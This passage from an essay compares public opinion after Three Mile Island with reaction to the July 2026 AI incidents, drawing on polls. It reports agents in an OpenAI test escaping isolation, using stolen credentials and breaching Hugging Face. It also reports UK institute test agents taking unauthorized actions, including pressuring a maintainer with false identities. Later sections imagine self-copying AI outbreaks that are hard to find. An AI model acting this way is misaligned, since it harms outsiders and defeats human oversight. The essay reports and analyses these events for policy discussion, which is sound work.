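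Nelkin's explanation is that French courts, parties and local governments gave opponents almost no way to affect nuclear policy, so few people expected protest to change anything. Opponents in other countries had more options. West German courts had in effect halted new plants until the government solved the problem of nuclear waste, which it hoped to do with a disposal and reprocessing site at Gorleben in Lower Saxony. An international commission was reviewing the site in March 1979 when news of the accident arrived. More than 50,000 people demonstrated, and the state's prime minister, Ernst Albrecht, announced that his government could not go ahead against such opposition.

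In Sweden, opinion hardened against nuclear power, and the Social Democrats called a referendum to keep the issue out of the coming election. The option that would add six reactors narrowly won, with 39.4 percent of the vote. The title of Arne Kaijser's chapter in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* describes the vote as the referendum that "preserved" nuclear power in Sweden. The program survived a large change in opinion, while a major project stopped in West Germany, where opinion had barely moved. Austrian voters had blocked a finished plant in a 1978 referendum, before the accident, also by about one percentage point.

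Political openness explains these policies better than it explains the polls. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995) that it can explain both, because people are more likely to join an antinuclear movement, and to accept its view of the danger, where the movement has managed to block or delay reactors. They test this mainly on Chernobyl, not Three Mile Island, by counting antinuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries from 1975 to 1989. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany, grew more modestly in Switzerland, and drew few extra people in France and none in the Netherlands.

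Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the surge in West German protest to a conflict over nuclear power that was already under way. Less than a month before the Chernobyl explosion, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the largest opposition party was against the plant too. The Dutch government, by contrast, faced an election soon after Chernobyl and quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, leaving protesters little to oppose. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that the physical facts of an accident explain little about how people respond.

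Koopmans and Duyvendak's own figures leave some doubt about that, because West Germany and Switzerland, which had more protest than France and the Netherlands, also received larger average doses from Chernobyl in the first year. They reply that nobody could estimate the doses reliably in the first weeks, and that parts of France recorded radiation up to 400 times the normal level. They also discuss a study by the sociologist Edward Walsh, who found that protest increased strongly around Harrisburg after Three Mile Island. This suggests that direct exposure to danger does matter, although Walsh too gave some credit to groups that existed before the accident.

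European reactions to Three Mile Island differed between countries even though no fallout reached Europe, so unequal fallout can't explain the differences. This supports the view that domestic politics can enlarge or limit the effect of an accident. But West German opinion doesn't fit that view well. West Germany had helpful courts and a strong anti-nuclear movement that had recently won a victory at Gorleben, yet its polls hardly changed. Perhaps most West Germans had already made up their minds by 1979, so one more accident, far away, changed few opinions.

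## Did the contained AI incidents of 2026 alarm the public or reassure it?

The AI incidents of July 2026 seem neither to have frightened Americans, as Three Mile Island did, nor to have calmed them. In two separate tests that month, AI systems went beyond their instructions and acted against outsiders. The best before-and-after comparison shows almost no change in concern once the incidents were known. Many Americans had already made up their minds about AI by then, and concern had risen sharply over the previous year or so. Similarly, West Germans may have reacted so little to Three Mile Island because most of them had already made up their minds about nuclear power.

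### Two tests that went out of bounds

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, could attack computer systems. It had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, which was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. According to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, the agents got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, whose site is a hub for AI developers. They apparently did so to get information they needed for their task. OpenAI called the episode unprecedented.

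OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. The public first heard of it from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

The other case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, summarizes the institute's August 4 report. In July, the institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real online projects and people. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, and the institute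 published its account within about five weeks of the tests.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but ordinary AI products don't misbehave at that rate, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do at their most capable.

Both incidents fit the idea of a contained accident reasonably well. A technology failed in a way its operators had not intended, and the confirmed harm was a break-in at one company. Neither came close to producing a self-sustaining population of AI systems, which would have to find its own computing power and keep running after its developers tried to stop it. People had started the tests and set the tasks the agents were working on.

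Experts disagreed about the Hugging Face attack as soon as OpenAI announced its role. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it a warning shot, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it a wake-up call. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that people have attacked computers since the internet began, and that the same abilities help defenders.

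Thickstun also noted that OpenAI was trying to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Met Ed had an obvious interest in playing down its accident in 1979, so when the company admitted something bad, people had reason to think the truth was worse. An AI company, by contrast, may gain from looking dangerous, so some people will discount even a frank admission, which could weaken the alarm an incident causes.

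### The polls that span July

Measuring the effect of the incidents requires a poll question asked both before and after them. The clearest example is a question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans expected more harm and 34 percent more good. Another survey released on September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put those figures at 53 percent and 34 percent.

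In April 2025, only 44 percent expected more harm. That figure rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents, then fell by two points in the six months that included them.

A two-point drop is too small to count as reassurance. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the September one was about as precise, a real change of up to about five points could have gone unnoticed. Opposition to new nuclear plants rose 11 points in the week after Three Mile Island, and a jump that large would probably have shown up. The surveys might have missed it if it had faded by September, as much of the first reaction in 1979 had faded by August, but that is less likely here because warnings about rogue agents were again in the news when the September results came out.

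One other series extends past July. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 46 percent of people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, almost the same share as in late 2024.

The Rutgers average stayed flat because two large changes canceled each other out. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The incidents are an unlikely cause of this reversal, since they would have had to alarm one party and reassure the other. Party politics is a simpler explanation, and the comparison also covers nearly two years.

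### When concern rose

Other survey series help date the rise in concern because they end before OpenAI's announcement. YouGov (2025) tracked views of AI's effect on society up to June 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one that ended on July 19, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives no interview dates, but Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the results by July 29, so the interviews almost certainly took place before the news broke.

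| Pollster and measure | Earlier reading (%) | Later reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34 (December 2024) | 47 (June 2025) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31 (2025) | 39 (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42 (February–March 2026) | 39 (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centers in their area | 49 (February–March 2026) | 61 (June–July 2026) |

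The series differ on the exact timing. Gallup's figure was 40 percent in 2023, so this year's increase only returned it to that level. Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52 percent chose that, which is why so few chose "more harm" compared with Quinnipiac's surveys. But the large increases in the table almost certainly all came before OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. Only the last few days of Annenberg's interviews followed Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in.

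The Annenberg surveys are the most precise of these because the same 1,241 Americans answered both. Their general expectations of AI barely changed between late winter and early summer, but opposition to local data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI systems run on, grew by about 12 points.

The other polls of 2026 show that worry about AI's speed was still widespread after the incidents, but not whether the incidents had changed it. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in a May survey by YouGov and the *Economist*. In October the figure was 64 percent in a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Different organizations ran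 the two surveys, and a seven-point gap between pollsters is ordinary, so the lower figure does not establish that the incidents reassured people.

An alarming trend is just as easy to construct from surveys that differ in wording and method. In June 2025, YouGov found 43 percent of Americans concerned about AI "causing the end of the human race", up from 37 percent that March. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 30-point gap is too large to dismiss altogether, and fear of extinction may well have grown over those fifteen months. But we cannot tell from these two surveys when it grew or by how much, because it takes less worry to agree that a technology could threaten survival than to be concerned that it will end the human race, and YouGov used an online panel while Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone.

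Quinnipiac's repeated question leaves a gap in the evidence because it concerns daily life, where an attack on a company most people never use gives them little reason to expect more harm. Someone could have become much more afraid of a catastrophe in July and still have given the same answer in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from September 18–21, is the strongest hint that such fear grew. It found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But concern had also been rising quickly in YouGov's surveys in early 2025, so a continued rise would not by itself be evidence that the incidents caused it.

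### Machines that act alone, and people who use them

If the incidents changed how people thought about AI, the change should be clearest in their fear of systems that act on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that by September a majority of Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, about eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

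But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents. A third is still a large share for a danger that was science fiction until recently. Nobody had asked this question before July, so the share may have been much smaller in the spring.

Americans had little trust in the companies to manage either danger. In September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust had already been growing. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share who thought the people or organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026.

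Unlike the public in 1979, Americans already had low expectations of the people in charge when they heard about these failures. News that an AI company had lost control of its agents would confirm what many of them already thought, so they would learn less from it. Low expectations would therefore explain a flat response without any inoculation, and would also make the incidents a weak test of the hypothesis.

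### Concern without priority

People can fear something and still not think about it when they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. About 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two priorities, and about 2 percent thought it likely and did rank it there. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These ratios are rough because the figures are rounded, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority.

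Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. He expects opinion to move quickly once they do, as it did when voters turned on Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, a change that earlier polls had not predicted. The Hugging Face attack was real but remote from most people, since it closed no schools and gave nobody a reason to leave home.

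AI had not become a priority for voters by the midterm elections on November 3. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AP-NORC found the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI before the vote. Afterward, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a *Newsweek* webinar that when his firm asked what had driven people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option," at 1 percent. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that when the same respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

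The 6 percent in June and the 1 percent in November can't be compared directly to show a decline. Voters in June could name two issues, which makes secondary concerns more likely to appear, while Buchanan's figure seems to record only what mattered most. Still, AI would hardly have come last if the summer's incidents and the warnings that followed had made it a leading issue.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This is mostly compatible with Buchanan, because the two figures count different things. A voter can call several things a major factor, and data centers were not the most important issue in the CBS poll either. Someone who votes against a nearby data center because of its water use is also not necessarily voting about AI.

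### Jobs, data centers and warnings from the industry

Attributing the limited concern in the autumn to the incidents means discounting several other causes, most of which predate July.

Jobs are the most important source of public worry about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Gallup's figure for a similar question rose from 73 to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026. In Gallup's survey, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good grew from 36 to 47 percent, the largest increase of any age group. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also link young adults' growing concern to work. Losing a career they trained and borrowed for would affect them far more personally than an intrusion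 into another company's servers.

Industry leaders added to the worry. By October some were publicly calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford University law professor who spoke at the *Newsweek* webinar, thought that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced public anxiety. The effect of these warnings is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because a frightening test result may have prompted some of them. If so, the incidents were partly responsible for the anxiety the warnings caused, just as the reactor accident of 1979 was responsible for the effect of the evacuation advice.

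Opposition to data centers has the least to do with rogue AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. From a list of three possible reasons, 72 percent of the opponents chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

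That list had no option for disliking AI. In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, a survey team let people give their reasons in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65 percent were again opposed. Twenty-eight percent mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility bills. One person who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe" before companies built on a massive scale.

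Distrust was thus a real but secondary motive among the reasons people volunteered, though it may have influenced them more than they said. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Persily also thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but he warned against treating complaints about water and electricity as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

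On the eve of the election, EconoTimes reported a poll in which 72 percent were opposed. The poll was by another pollster, so it does not prove that opposition kept growing after the summer.

### What governments and voters did

In September 86 percent of Americans favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Americans had similar views on nuclear power in 1979, when most favored caution and few favored giving it up. But large majorities had wanted more regulation of AI before July too. In March 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who thought it had done too little was 65 percent in late winter and 68 percent in early summer, a difference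 well within sampling error.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets officials spend up to a month checking the most powerful new models for national security threats before companies release them, according to the report carried by KIRO 7. The order came too early to be a response to the Hugging Face attack, and it would have been a poor defense against it because the agents escaped during testing, before any release.

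Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the attack by calling for mandatory safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Three federal agencies took a milder approach on October 16, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review, a control incident occurs when a highly capable agent acts without instruction from an operator or attacker and significantly breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. The definition excludes a criminal's use of AI as a tool but covers the kind of failure that both July tests produced.

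The agencies advise developers to notify anyone affected, preserve the evidence, share appropriate information and check that containment works before they resume. These October practices are voluntary and create no legal duty to report. After the Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, owners had to meet the NRC's new requirements to get or keep a license.

The AI Security Institute also changed how it runs its own tests. By October 1 it had described extra network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs, and had acknowledged that no single layer of protection was enough. The nuclear regulator responded similarly to the Browns Ferry fire, an accident that engineers learned from but most of the public hardly noticed.

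The public's clearest decisions came on election day and concerned data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. The measures that passed included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban on construction in Ohio, but some were nonbinding statements of disapproval. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

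Local votes gave opponents of data centers a way to block them, much as emergency planning did for opponents of the Shoreham reactor. Some residents may have voted against data centers because they had no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents. Bans on data centers could slow AI development somewhat if enough places adopted them, but they would not require developers to contain their agents or to tell the public when agents escape.

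## Could a rogue AI outbreak share the features that mattered?

The AI agents that got loose in July 2026 attacked other people's systems, but they did not set up copies that could keep running without their developers. Suppose that in a rogue AI outbreak, a system does copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, and the copies spread for several days before engineers suppress them. Thousands of machines need cleaning, but nobody dies. Like Three Mile Island, this would be an obvious failure of the technology that did little measurable harm.

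*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis by writers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists escaped AI systems among the events that might change people's minds, but leaves them for later research. Since nobody can poll the public about an outbreak that hasn't happened, the best alternative is to ask which features of the 1979 accident it would share. Four deserve the most weight because none of the earlier reactor accidents had them: days of unresolved danger, advice to evacuate, officials who contradicted one another during the event, and live national coverage.

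### The features that set Three Mile Island apart

An outbreak could stay unresolved for longer than the reactor accident did. Engineers could measure the temperature of the core, and the crisis would end once the reactor was cold. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, and no instrument can count the copies of a file. A copy that isn't running can sit unnoticed on a disk. If there were 1,000 copies and searchers had an independent 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all would be about 37 percent (0.999^1000). To be 95 percent sure of finding every copy, they would need to cut the chance of missing any given one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

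These numbers are invented. Hardware could make the search easier, because the most capable models need many expensive, specialized chips, and the companies that rent them out can look for unusual activity. A dormant copy on an ordinary computer could do little. Engineers might be able to say that nothing dangerous was running without being sure that no copy existed. A small model that ran on ordinary machines would be much harder to rule out.

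How much an outbreak disrupted daily life might depend more on the precautions people took than on what the AI did. In 2021, hackers attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies gasoline and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers lined up to panic-buy gasoline. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts this with a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians. That attack was more sophisticated, but it lasted only a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community.

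At Colonial Pipeline, as at Three Mile Island, the precautions affected far more people than the failure did. The same could happen in an AI outbreak if a government told people to disconnect their devices, or if banks suspended online payments. If engineers could remove the AI's copies without such measures, most people would know about the outbreak only from the news.

Contradictory statements are very likely, because the developer, the owners of the infected computers and several governments would each know only part of what happened. ElcomSoft, which makes forensic software, points out that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack without knowing which model was responsible or who was operating it.

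The people reassuring and warning the public would also differ from those in 1979, when the company did most of the reassuring. In September 2026, President Trump was playing down the threat from AI (The Indian Express, *‘We need to slow down’*, 2026), while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six months to a year (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). During an outbreak, people would have to decide which of them to believe. But conflicting statements mattered so much near Three Mile Island because residents were deciding whether to leave. If an outbreak required no decision from the public, conflicting statements would probably cause more confusion than fear.

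News organizations would cover the outbreak live if the public learned of it while it was still spreading. A rising count of infected computers would give viewers a reason to check the news each evening, although reporters would have nothing like Three Mile Island's cooling towers to film.

### Dread, fiction, opposition and a place to protest

An outbreak would probably score high on dread risk and unfamiliarity, the qualities that made nuclear power frightening in Slovic's surveys. People would not have chosen the exposure, the controls would have visibly failed, and experts would disagree about how bad the next outbreak could be. But AI is more familiar than nuclear power because many people use it every day. Damage to computers also doesn't threaten people's bodies as radiation does, so some people would think of the outbreak as a bad computer virus.

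Films about machines that escape human control have been popular for decades, so reporters would have familiar stories to draw on. These stories could reduce alarm as well as increase it. *The China Syndrome* was about a believable plant with shoddy construction and a dishonest owner, but films about rogue AI more often involve wars or the end of civilization. A few thousand infected computers might seem minor by comparison.

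Organized opposition to AI already exists, and some of it comes from inside the industry, so reporters covering an outbreak would easily find critics with inside knowledge. Three engineers gave the antinuclear movement credibility when they resigned from General Electric in 1976. Fifty years later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that his posts drew more than 170 million views in under a week, and that over 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow development.

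There would be no obvious place to protest an AI outbreak. The people who stayed anxious longest after Three Mile Island lived near the plant, and they fought its owner for years. If an AI's copies were scattered across many countries, no local community would be affected in the same way. Protesters could gather at the developer's headquarters, but few of them would live nearby or worry that it was harming their children. An outbreak could therefore frighten more people than Three Mile Island did and still leave fewer of them with a reason to keep fighting years later.

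### What would make an outbreak easy to get used to

Americans had no widely remembered reactor crisis before 1979, but they have already heard about many AI failures. Veiga explains that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. That covers the Hugging Face attack, but also an Australian case reported in The Indian Express, in which an AI assistant trying to book a gym class exploited a software flaw and removed another customer from the waiting list. After enough stories of this kind, people learn little about how often AI misbehaves from news of another rogue agent. One reader of *A possible AI inoculation due to early robot uprising*, an online essay about a limited AI disaster, compares this to monkeypox, which got much less attention than the coronavirus because people were tired of pandemics.

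But the first AI system to spread on its own would be something new. People who already expected agents to cheat or break into computers might still be surprised that one could survive outside its developer's control. Later outbreaks would surprise them less.

Developers can also contain some failures before the public hears about them. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, state monitors detected radioactivity outside the plant on the first morning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so outsiders had little chance to notice its behavior until it reached their systems.

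An AI can also be repaired faster than a reactor, or at least appear to be. Workers took until 1990 to remove the fuel from Unit 2, and the clean-up repeatedly revived the argument over the plant. An AI company can retrain and re-release a model within months. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky complain that retraining suppresses bad behavior without explaining it. They contrast this with NASA's response to the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials and redesigned the spacecraft. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right, most customers can't tell a suppressed fault from a corrected one.

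Rising demand for AI would give companies and governments a reason to move on from an outbreak. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington later that July to push for the quick rollout of the model that had just broken into Hugging Face. AI companies can also sell their products as the defense against AI attacks, whereas utilities could not have sold new reactors as protection against nuclear accidents. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model in a cyberattack, it argued that the abilities they had used also made Claude crucial for defenders. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that much of the backlash against AI cyberattacks will turn into demand for AI defenses.

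Party loyalty could limit the alarm. According to Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Vice President JD Vance has dismissed concerns about AI safety as "hand-wringing", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has attributed them to "left-wing nut jobs". Some of their supporters would probably judge an outbreak by who was warning about it. But in the September 2026 polls, a substantial minority of Republicans also considered AI's risks very serious, which suggests that the effect of party loyalty would be limited.

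### Could data centers supply a veto point?

AI developers don't need a license comparable to a reactor owner's to build or run a model. The closest equivalent is local permission to build a data center, and the votes of November 2026 showed that residents are willing to withhold it.

Suffolk County's veto over Shoreham applied to the plant that might fail, but a town voting on a data center has no veto over the AI system that might cause an outbreak. A developer that loses a site can usually find another, and an outbreak might never involve the data center that the town is voting on.

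Disputes over where to build data centers could still sustain alarm. They give opponents regular meetings and a chance of winning. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought such opportunities made people more receptive to the antinuclear movement's view of the danger. An outbreak would add a safety argument to existing complaints about electricity and water. Siting would become a veto point for AI safety only if a state or the federal government required permit applicants to have something like a tested plan for finding and shutting down escaped copies. Otherwise, residents could win every local vote without making an outbreak less likely.

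### The case for inoculation

The inoculation hypothesis has at least one prominent advocate, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he says that AI accidents "kind of serve like vaccines". He predicts that after an accident that killed 12 people, others would point out that everyone else is still here and that smoking kills far more. Each accident would then seem to confirm that AI is "not that bad", and developers would continue. Yampolskiy thinks this loss of fear would be a bad thing, because he believes that advanced AI will be impossible to control and that society could not survive it.

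His evidence is a collection of AI failures, which grew more serious as the systems became more capable but never stopped the research. That shows that developers carried on, but not that the public became calmer. American utilities also kept running reactors after Three Mile Island while support for new plants collapsed.

A theory from psychology makes the hypothesis more plausible. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people about AI, describes William McGuire's 1961 proposal that exposure to a weak argument can protect people against a stronger one. The weak argument makes them realize their view could be challenged, so they prepare answers. A feeble outbreak is in effect a weak argument that AI is dangerous. People who hear about it may work out why it wasn't so bad (engineers found the copies, nobody died) and then give the same answers when someone warns of a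 more capable system. AI companies would have a strong incentive to repeat those answers. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses also support the hypothesis.

But McGuire's theory is about people defending a view they already hold. Someone who already distrusts AI, as many Americans do, has no reason to look for arguments that an outbreak was harmless, and may practice answering the company's reassurances. Inoculation should therefore work best on people who like or depend on AI, such as heavy users and investors. They may have disproportionate influence because some of them make decisions about AI.

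Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, objected that it matters how people die. He thought the public would weigh deaths from greater reliance on automation against its benefits, as it does with cars, but would react differently to an AI system that murdered people. If so, the copies' behavior could matter more than the damage they caused. Copies that spread like an ordinary virus would be easier to dismiss than copies that tricked technicians into leaving them alone.

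*A possible AI inoculation due to early robot uprising* also uses the vaccine metaphor, but makes the opposite prediction to Yampolskiy's. It describes a devastating attack by AI systems too weak to kill everyone, which changes attitudes in time to prevent something worse. A reader suggests a milder version in which an AI system takes over a large share of the world's computers for some pointless calculation and infuriates the people who can no longer use them. Whether an outbreak helped protect people from AI or made them less afraid of it would depend on whether they saw it as a warning.

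### Would people see it as a warning?

Some AI security experts had thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to force governments to act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *Preparing for a warning shot* makes the more modest claim that a concrete incident could make it possible to discuss policies such as pauses and mandatory oversight.

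On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, supporters of AI regulation have drawn seven lessons from the 1979 accident:

1. A warning shot can change public opinion a great deal.
2. Its physical size does not determine how strongly people react.
3. Fiction and news coverage can increase the alarm.
4. Distrust of the authorities can increase it too.
5. People do not need to understand a technology to fear it.
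6. Campaigners need allies to turn concern into rules.
7. New laws are likely to be ineffective by default, while the industry may regulate itself better.

The second and fifth lessons fit the evidence well. People ignored deadlier reactor accidents, and in 1975 many believed that a power plant could explode like a bomb. The first is too strong, because most of the turn against nuclear power came after the initial shock faded. The third is right about news coverage, but nobody has shown that *The China Syndrome* itself frightened many people. Distrust certainly made the evacuation worse, but it may add less alarm with AI, because people already expect little of the companies.

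The sixth lesson is sensible. Opponents of data centers are obvious potential allies, though many of them want cheaper electricity more than safer AI. The seventh lesson underrates government, since the NRC's new requirements probably helped make reactors safer.

Other campaigners warn against counting on a warning shot. They argue that people recognize one only if they already know what it would mean and what to do about it, and that otherwise they are usually confused. If an AI system killed patients in several intensive care units, one hospital might blame a power failure and another a software update, and the public might lose interest before investigators found the real cause. The early days of an outbreak could easily look similar, with each company reporting what seemed to be an ordinary break-in.

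*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* unintentionally supports this argument. Its author did nothing about his unhealthy diet until a blood test showed a high level of fat, then changed it almost immediately. The result worked as a warning because he already knew what it meant. But Three Mile Island suggests that the whole public doesn't need to have such knowledge beforehand. Most Americans supported nuclear power in March 1979, and a small number of prepared critics and reporters were enough to explain what a meltdown might mean. Their preparation was not sufficient to cause lasting alarm, since the same critics had been active during the Browns Ferry fire, which had no similar effect.

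In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or an easily fixed bug. His example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. Because it could not carry out its threats, people found it funny, and Microsoft patched it. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* defines a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people much more worried. This illustrates the circularity Gwern complains about, because an event that failed to alarm those people would not count as a warning shot.

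Reactions to the Hugging Face attack support Gwern's view. Axios treated it as a warning to people who defend computer networks. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* put more blame on poor monitoring by the people running the models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". In September 2026, Franzen wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he was more afraid of people using AI to hurt one another. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack a warning shot that has received less attention than it deserves. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the attack was new and asks why it had as much effect as it did.

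But Gwern's conclusion that there will be no AI warning shots doesn't follow. People could also have called the stuck valve at Three Mile Island an easily fixed fault, and some engineers had dismissed the same fault in 1977. Yet after the accident two years later, much of the country drew a more alarming conclusion. His argument shows that nobody can tell from the physical facts alone how people will interpret an outbreak, but features such as prolonged uncertainty could still influence their interpretation.

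Soares and Yudkowsky accept that a warning shot is possible but doubt that it would lead to the right response. They think a superintelligent AI system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any outbreak that engineers contain must involve a much weaker system. Companies could then blame the outbreak on the system's weakness and propose to build something smarter. After Chernobyl, the nuclear industry similarly stressed how American reactors differed, but opposition to new reactors still rose.

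They also point out that the coronavirus pandemic did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. But after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. These examples fit what happened in 1979 and 1980, when the reforms that moved fastest were those officials had already started. An AI outbreak would similarly favor whoever had a plan ready, whether or not the plan addressed the outbreak's cause.

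One argument for expecting a stronger response to AI is that it threatens politicians themselves. A rogue AI system might kill the president, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, so leaders who understood the danger would treat it like a hostile foreign power and act before voters demanded it. The pandemic is a discouraging precedent, because risky research continued even after the virus infected several heads of government. Governments also understood the power of nuclear weapons early, and they responded first by building them.

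The argument is still useful because an outbreak could change policy without alarming the public, as the Browns Ferry fire did. An AI outbreak would also probably cross borders within hours. The Three Mile Island accident did not cross borders, and it led to no treaty. Chernobyl's fallout spread across Europe, and within five months governments agreed on two international conventions, using an existing UN-affiliated agency that had the experts to draft them. AI has no agency with comparable standing.

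### The fear of too much alarm

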